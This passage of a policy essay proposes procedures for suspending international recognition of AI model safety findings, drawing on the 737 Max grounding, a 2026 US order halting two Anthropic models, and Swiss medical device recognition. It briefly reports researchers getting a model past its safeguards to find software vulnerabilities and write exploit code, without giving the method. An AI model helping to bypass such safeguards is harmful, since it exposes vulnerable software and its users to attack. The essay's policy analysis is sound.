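The FAA cleared the modified 737 Max in November 2020, and Brazil and Canada cleared it before Europe did, according to Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (2021). Europe followed on 27 January 2021. China approved the design changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, almost four years after it grounded the aircraft. The pandemic had cut demand and China's relations with Washington were poor, so outsiders can't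 tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns.

Europe also became less willing to rely on the FAA. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told a European Parliament committee that EASA had become steadily less involved in FAA-approved projects since the agreement took effect in 2011, and that it would now be more independent, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). He said his agency "did not rely on others" for its flight tests and simulator sessions. That was nearly true, though EASA's own report mentions one failure case for which it relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic limited access to Boeing's simulator. But Europe did not end the agreement or stop accepting American certificates for other aircraft.

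### A suspension procedure

An AI agreement should let a state act before it has proof. Under the 1998 agreement between the European Community and the United States, for example, a regulator that finds that a product may endanger people can immediately withdraw it or ban imports, but must give the other side its reasons within 15 days.

Fifteen days is too long to wait for notice about a model that millions of people may be using. Britain should send notice within a day and include the version of Heron 5, the score, and a harmless task that the American institute can use to reproduce the result. If only dangerous tasks reproduce it, Britain should send them through a secure channel.

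Britain could take provisional measures on the same day. It would stop relying on the finding for Heron 5 and could limit sales to vetted customers or ask the developer to strengthen its filters. These measures should lapse after, say, 30 days unless a retest supports them or the other side obstructs the retest. Otherwise a government could protect its own AI companies by keeping a weak accusation open for years. Under the EU's product rules, by contrast, when one member state restricts an unsafe product, the measure counts as justified unless another member state or the Commission objects within a fixed period, often two or three months.

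The joint retest could copy the aviation review by including an outside chair, testers who had no part in the original finding, and people from third countries. It should be much narrower, because the aviation reviewers worked for about five months and the FAA had told them it would not use their work to decide when the aircraft could fly. A retest team would only have to fill in the scores in the table above and read the logs, which might take two weeks. It couldn't do this if the developer had deleted the March version, so the agreement should require developers to keep every version that a finding covers.

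Officials must then decide whether to suspend recognition of one model, one laboratory or the whole national system. One wrong finding is weak evidence against a laboratory. In the earlier example of an honest institute, 2.4% of reassuring findings were wrong. If the joint team rechecks ten other models that such an institute has cleared, the chance of at least one more error is

1 − 0.976¹⁰ ≈ 22%,

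and the chance of two or more is about 2%. A sensible rule would be to suspend only Heron 5 if the team finds no more than one further error, and the institute if it finds two or more. The team should use methods that existed when the institute did the original tests, or it will blame the institute for not knowing about later inventions.

Suspending the whole national system makes sense only if the government is at fault, for example if it ordered the concealment or blocked the retest. Even then, Britain could take a milder step first, much as the FAA freezes a foreign country's flights at current levels while it reassesses that country's aviation authority.

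Under the 1998 agreement, if the parties suspend a certifier, its earlier results remain valid unless a regulator rejects them on safety or similar grounds. That default suits electrical goods, but for AI, Britain should recheck earlier findings in order of danger, starting with models that scored just below the threshold and those whose weights anyone can download.

The institute and the developer should both be able to appeal a suspension, since the developer loses sales and may know what went wrong. Three evaluators from uninvolved countries could decide within a few weeks whether the evidence supported the suspension and whether the suspension went too far. Restrictions on the model should stay in force during the appeal, because a delay usually does less harm to the developer than reopening access to a dangerous model could do to others.

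EASA's conditions are a good basis for restoring recognition. The joint team would have to understand the cause, Britain itself would have to approve the remedy, and reviewers would have to look for similar faults in the institute's other work. Instead of EASA's pilot training condition, the institute would have to pass a new proficiency round. The agreement should set a date by which Britain must either restore recognition or explain why it won't, so that a suspension doesn't continue because nobody wants to end it.

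### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States stopped access to two AI models without any of these steps. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order would have required Anthropic to get a licence to export the models or transfer them within the United States, according to an Axios report cited in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

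The US government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so other testers with the Amazon report could check the result.

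Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026). He said no review by other departments was necessary. The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, for an order that covered every foreign national. It also questions whether a user who prompts the model and receives an answer has received its technology. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

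The dispute ended through private negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

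The order took effect quickly, as an emergency measure must. But British customers lost access even though the British institute had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and no agreement gave Britain a right to see the American evidence, join a retest or comment on the conditions. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. A recognition agreement probably couldn't have prevented the order, because governments rarely give up the right to act on national security grounds. But it could have required the United States to tell its partners why it acted, so that they could decide whether their own citizens were at risk.

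Nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was, either. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A recognition agreement could use a similar scale to decide which discoveries require urgent notice, although governments shouldn't let developers write the scale alone.

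### Losing recognition for political reasons

Switzerland lost the EU's recognition of its medical device certificates in 2021, although nobody had accused its laboratories of poor work. Under a mutual recognition agreement in force since 2002, Swiss bodies could certify devices for the EU market, and EU bodies could certify them for the Swiss market. The two sides had to update the agreement when new EU rules on medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021. The European Commission would not do so without progress on a much broader treaty about Swiss access to the EU's single market. The Swiss government broke off negotiations on that treaty the day the new rules took effect.

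Swiss manufacturers suddenly had to meet the same requirements as companies from any other non-EU country, including appointing a representative in the EU and changing their labels. The EU stopped accepting device certificates from Swiss bodies. The industry association estimated the cost at 114 million Swiss francs initially and 75 million a year after that. Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates because its hospitals depended on European products. The Swiss regulator lost access to the EU's shared work on monitoring devices, so a political dispute also made safety problems harder to spot. In December 2024 negotiators agreed a package that would update the agreement.

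The EU was able to end recognition of the certificates without a safeguard clause, by leaving the old text unchanged while its own law changed. AI testers will change their methods far more often than the EU changes its medical device law, so a government with an unrelated grievance would have frequent chances to end recognition the same way. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting a technical committee update test methods, with updates taking effect automatically unless a member objects on safety grounds. If recognition did lapse, existing findings could stay valid for a year, and members should continue to warn each other about dangerous models, as the United States and China plan to do through their incident channel.

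### When withdrawal comes too late

A regulator can ground an aircraft because it knows where the aircraft is. A model that runs on its developer's servers is nearly as easy to stop. Anthropic disabled its two models within a day of the order, but a developer can't take back advice that users have already saved.

Suppose Heron 5 gives dangerous help, and a group needs to work with it for 60 days to get what it wants. Groups start at a steady rate from the day of release. If the developer switches the model off on day 90, a third of the groups that started have finished, because they began in the first 30 days. If it waits until day 180, two-thirds have finished. The switch-off date depends on when somebody notices the danger as well as on how fast governments act, so a 30-day suspension procedure is of little use if nobody rechecks the model after release.

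Withdrawing recognition from a model with published weights does almost nothing to stop an attacker. Britain could forbid companies to host Heron 5 and ask websites to remove it, which would stop most ordinary users, but anyone planning an attack could keep a private copy or download one abroad. A finding that Heron 5 is dangerous might even draw attention to it. Governments would have to protect the targets instead, for example by warning hospitals or repairing vulnerable software. A recognising state should therefore insist on a second independent test before a developer publishes a model's weights, unless the model scores far below the threshold.

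### Why a government might not suspend an ally

Britain depends on the United States for access to most of the strongest models. In September 2026 the White House asked for models to be held back from the British institute, a request since dropped. A senior US official described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Politico reporting relayed by ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British minister who suspended an American finding would have to consider whether the next model would arrive late. Suspending the whole American system would also take models away from British companies, and might upset intelligence cooperation unrelated to AI.

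These costs are certain and immediate, while the danger is uncertain and the minister may never learn whether the suspension prevented anything, so it is tempting to ask for more evidence. After the Lion Air crash, EASA followed the FAA's judgement that pilots needed clearer instructions, and the aircraft kept flying for four more months. That decision was reasonable given what regulators knew at the time, and there is no sign that diplomacy influenced it. But it shows how easily a recognising authority can adopt the issuing authority's account of what went wrong.

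An agreement could make suspension less of an accusation by making it automatic. If any member's institute got a score above the threshold from a model with a recognised finding, recognition of that finding would stop until the retest. The minister would need to act only if they wanted to keep recognising it. Members could also agree that this first suspension applies to one model and implies no fault by the institute that made the finding. That institute would often not be at fault, since better elicitation is one of the most likely causes of the higher score.

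The trigger would help only states that have, or can use, an institute able to get that score. Smaller states could arrange to suspend recognition automatically when two other members do, so that they wouldn't have to confront Washington alone.
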